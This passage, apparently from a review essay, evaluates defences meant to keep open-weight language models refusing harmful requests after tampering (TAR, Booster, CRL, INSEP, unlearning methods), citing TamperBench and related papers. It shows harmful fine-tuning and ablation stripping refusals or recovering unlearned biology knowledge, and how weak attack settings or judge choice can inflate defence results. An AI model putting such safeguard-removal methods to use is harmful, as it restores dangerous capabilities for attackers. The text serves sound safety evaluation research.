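TAR was the partial exception, as its model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering and had a worst-case harm score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% without the defence. Formatting errors explain only a small part of this gap. The model left out the required letter in 22% of its replies, but a more lenient judge raised its score only to 24%.

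Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL and two other defences left the malicious average within 0.04 of its undefended value on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. None of the seven resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

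### How settings change the verdict

A fine-tuning test can make a defence look strong if the training run is too weak. Hossain and colleagues show this with a deliberately weakened attack, limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful data. When they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, the harm score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full attack, every version of Booster and TAR in the same experiment had a harm score of at least 0.82.

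TAR's published results follow the same pattern. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to prove robust under the red-teaming its developers considered. That claim covers one set of attacks, and TamperBench used a different set with tuned settings. Both results can be correct, but only TamperBench's can be used to predict how TAR will perform against an attacker who searches for effective settings.

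Casper and colleagues, whose review Hossain and colleagues cite, found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When other teams tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses several case studies to examine defences of this kind, and cautions against relying too heavily on these defences in their current state. Hossain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that unreliable tests of tamper resistance have led to conclusions that other researchers later contested or overturned.

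The choice of judge also matters. TamperBench's main results come from a general language model that applies the StrongREJECT criteria. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the replies with a smaller evaluator trained to predict the overall grade, the malicious averages fell to 0.76 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.41 for its released TAR version. That makes TAR look like a fairly strong defence, whereas the main judge's worst-case scores differed by only 0.12. The judge alone doesn't explain this gap, because one comparison uses averages and the other uses worst cases, but an author could make TAR look much stronger or weaker by choosing which pair to report.

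### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompt attacks with model tampering against unlearning, a harder kind of safeguard than refusal training. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training only makes the model unwilling to share it. The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tested five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning. They measured the remaining knowledge with a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 0.25.

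Four of the eight methods, at the stage of training where each had worked best, gave these scores:

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Circuit Breakers appeared to remove nearly all of the knowledge targeted for unlearning when tested only with prompt attacks, but tampering recovered most of it. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. TAR was the most resistant, but its model's text was often not fluent.

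If 16 steps of fine-tuning can recover knowledge that developers tried to delete, a fine-tune that only has to restore the model's willingness to comply may need no more. The defences could therefore have failed well before the end of Brugere and colleagues' 100 steps.

Che and colleagues also analysed how the success of each attack varied across models. Three statistical components accounted for 89% of the variation, and the first seemed to separate the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the others. A model's resistance to other attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to harmful training. The suite didn't include directional ablation, so this is only indirect evidence about ablation defences.

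Brugere and colleagues cite this work to justify their choice of attacks, arguing that tampering gives a conservative estimate of the worst case. The evidence supports a narrower claim. Che and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning usually elicited more than the best prompt attack did, so a developer can use it to estimate cautiously what unknown prompts might achieve. This is a reason to include fine-tuning in a test, but INSEP's main evaluation leaves it out.

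### Three controls

Brugere and colleagues include the most basic comparison, an undefended model. Without it, readers could tell from INSEP's 0.717 that the model had become harmful, but not whether the defence had helped. The comparison should also include harm scores from before training, because defended and undefended models may start with different scores.

A harmless fine-tune of equal length shows whether the harmful examples matter or whether any training removes the defence. This matters because many people fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary tasks. If harmless training restores compliance with harmful requests, those users will remove the defence without meaning to.

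In TamperBench, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless training alone and 0.85 after malicious attacks. CRL lowered the first score to 0.26 but left the second unchanged, so it may offer some protection against accidental harm but none against attackers. Hossain and colleagues used the same search for both kinds of training and kept the most harmful result each time, so 0.35 is close to a worst case for harmless training. An ordinary user's fine-tune would probably cause less harm.

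An evaluator can also use the harmless fine-tune to test an ablation defence, by repeating the ablation attacks on the fine-tuned model. Further training on unrelated text might restore the difference in means that INSEP suppresses. Ablation might then work again, but the harm score alone would not show this, because the model would still refuse before ablation. INSEP's evaluation does not include this test.

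The third control is a curve of harm against training steps. Suppose the undefended model and defence A both reach a harm score of 0.5 after 5 steps, defence B reaches it after 80, and all three score 0.75 after 100. If harm were measured only at 100 steps, the two defences would look equally useless, although B forces the attacker to train for 16 times as many steps to reach 0.5. The curve shows this delay, so a buyer can judge whether it matters. It may not, because 80 steps on a small model may still take only minutes.

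Two details can make the curve misleading. The number of examples per step varies, so authors should also report the number of examples and the computing time. Evaluators also need to tune the attack separately for each fine-tuning length, because default settings that suit the defended model badly can make it seem that the defence is slowing the attacker down.

Repeating the runs with different seeds would show how much of a small gap is noise. General ability scores at each point would show whether the attacked model still works, as they do for repeated ablation.

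### Who reports such tests

Developers of ablation defences rarely report fine-tuning tests. Brugere and colleagues' survey lists none for the five earlier defences, although it misses Kuo and colleagues' test of ART.

Companies that release open-weight models disclose little more. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures from leading open-weight developers don't suggest that they thoroughly test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards, and Meta generally gives no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

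Developers rarely publish tests like those reported for gpt-oss. Some may run such tests privately, but a buyer can't rely on unpublished results.

A developer can also use a harmful fine-tune to measure how capable the model is at dangerous tasks after it has stopped refusing, which would show what the developer is releasing. Testing the refusals again may reveal little, since refusals have not survived tuned attacks on any model in TamperBench. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* supports this kind of measurement by evaluating models with and without their safeguards.
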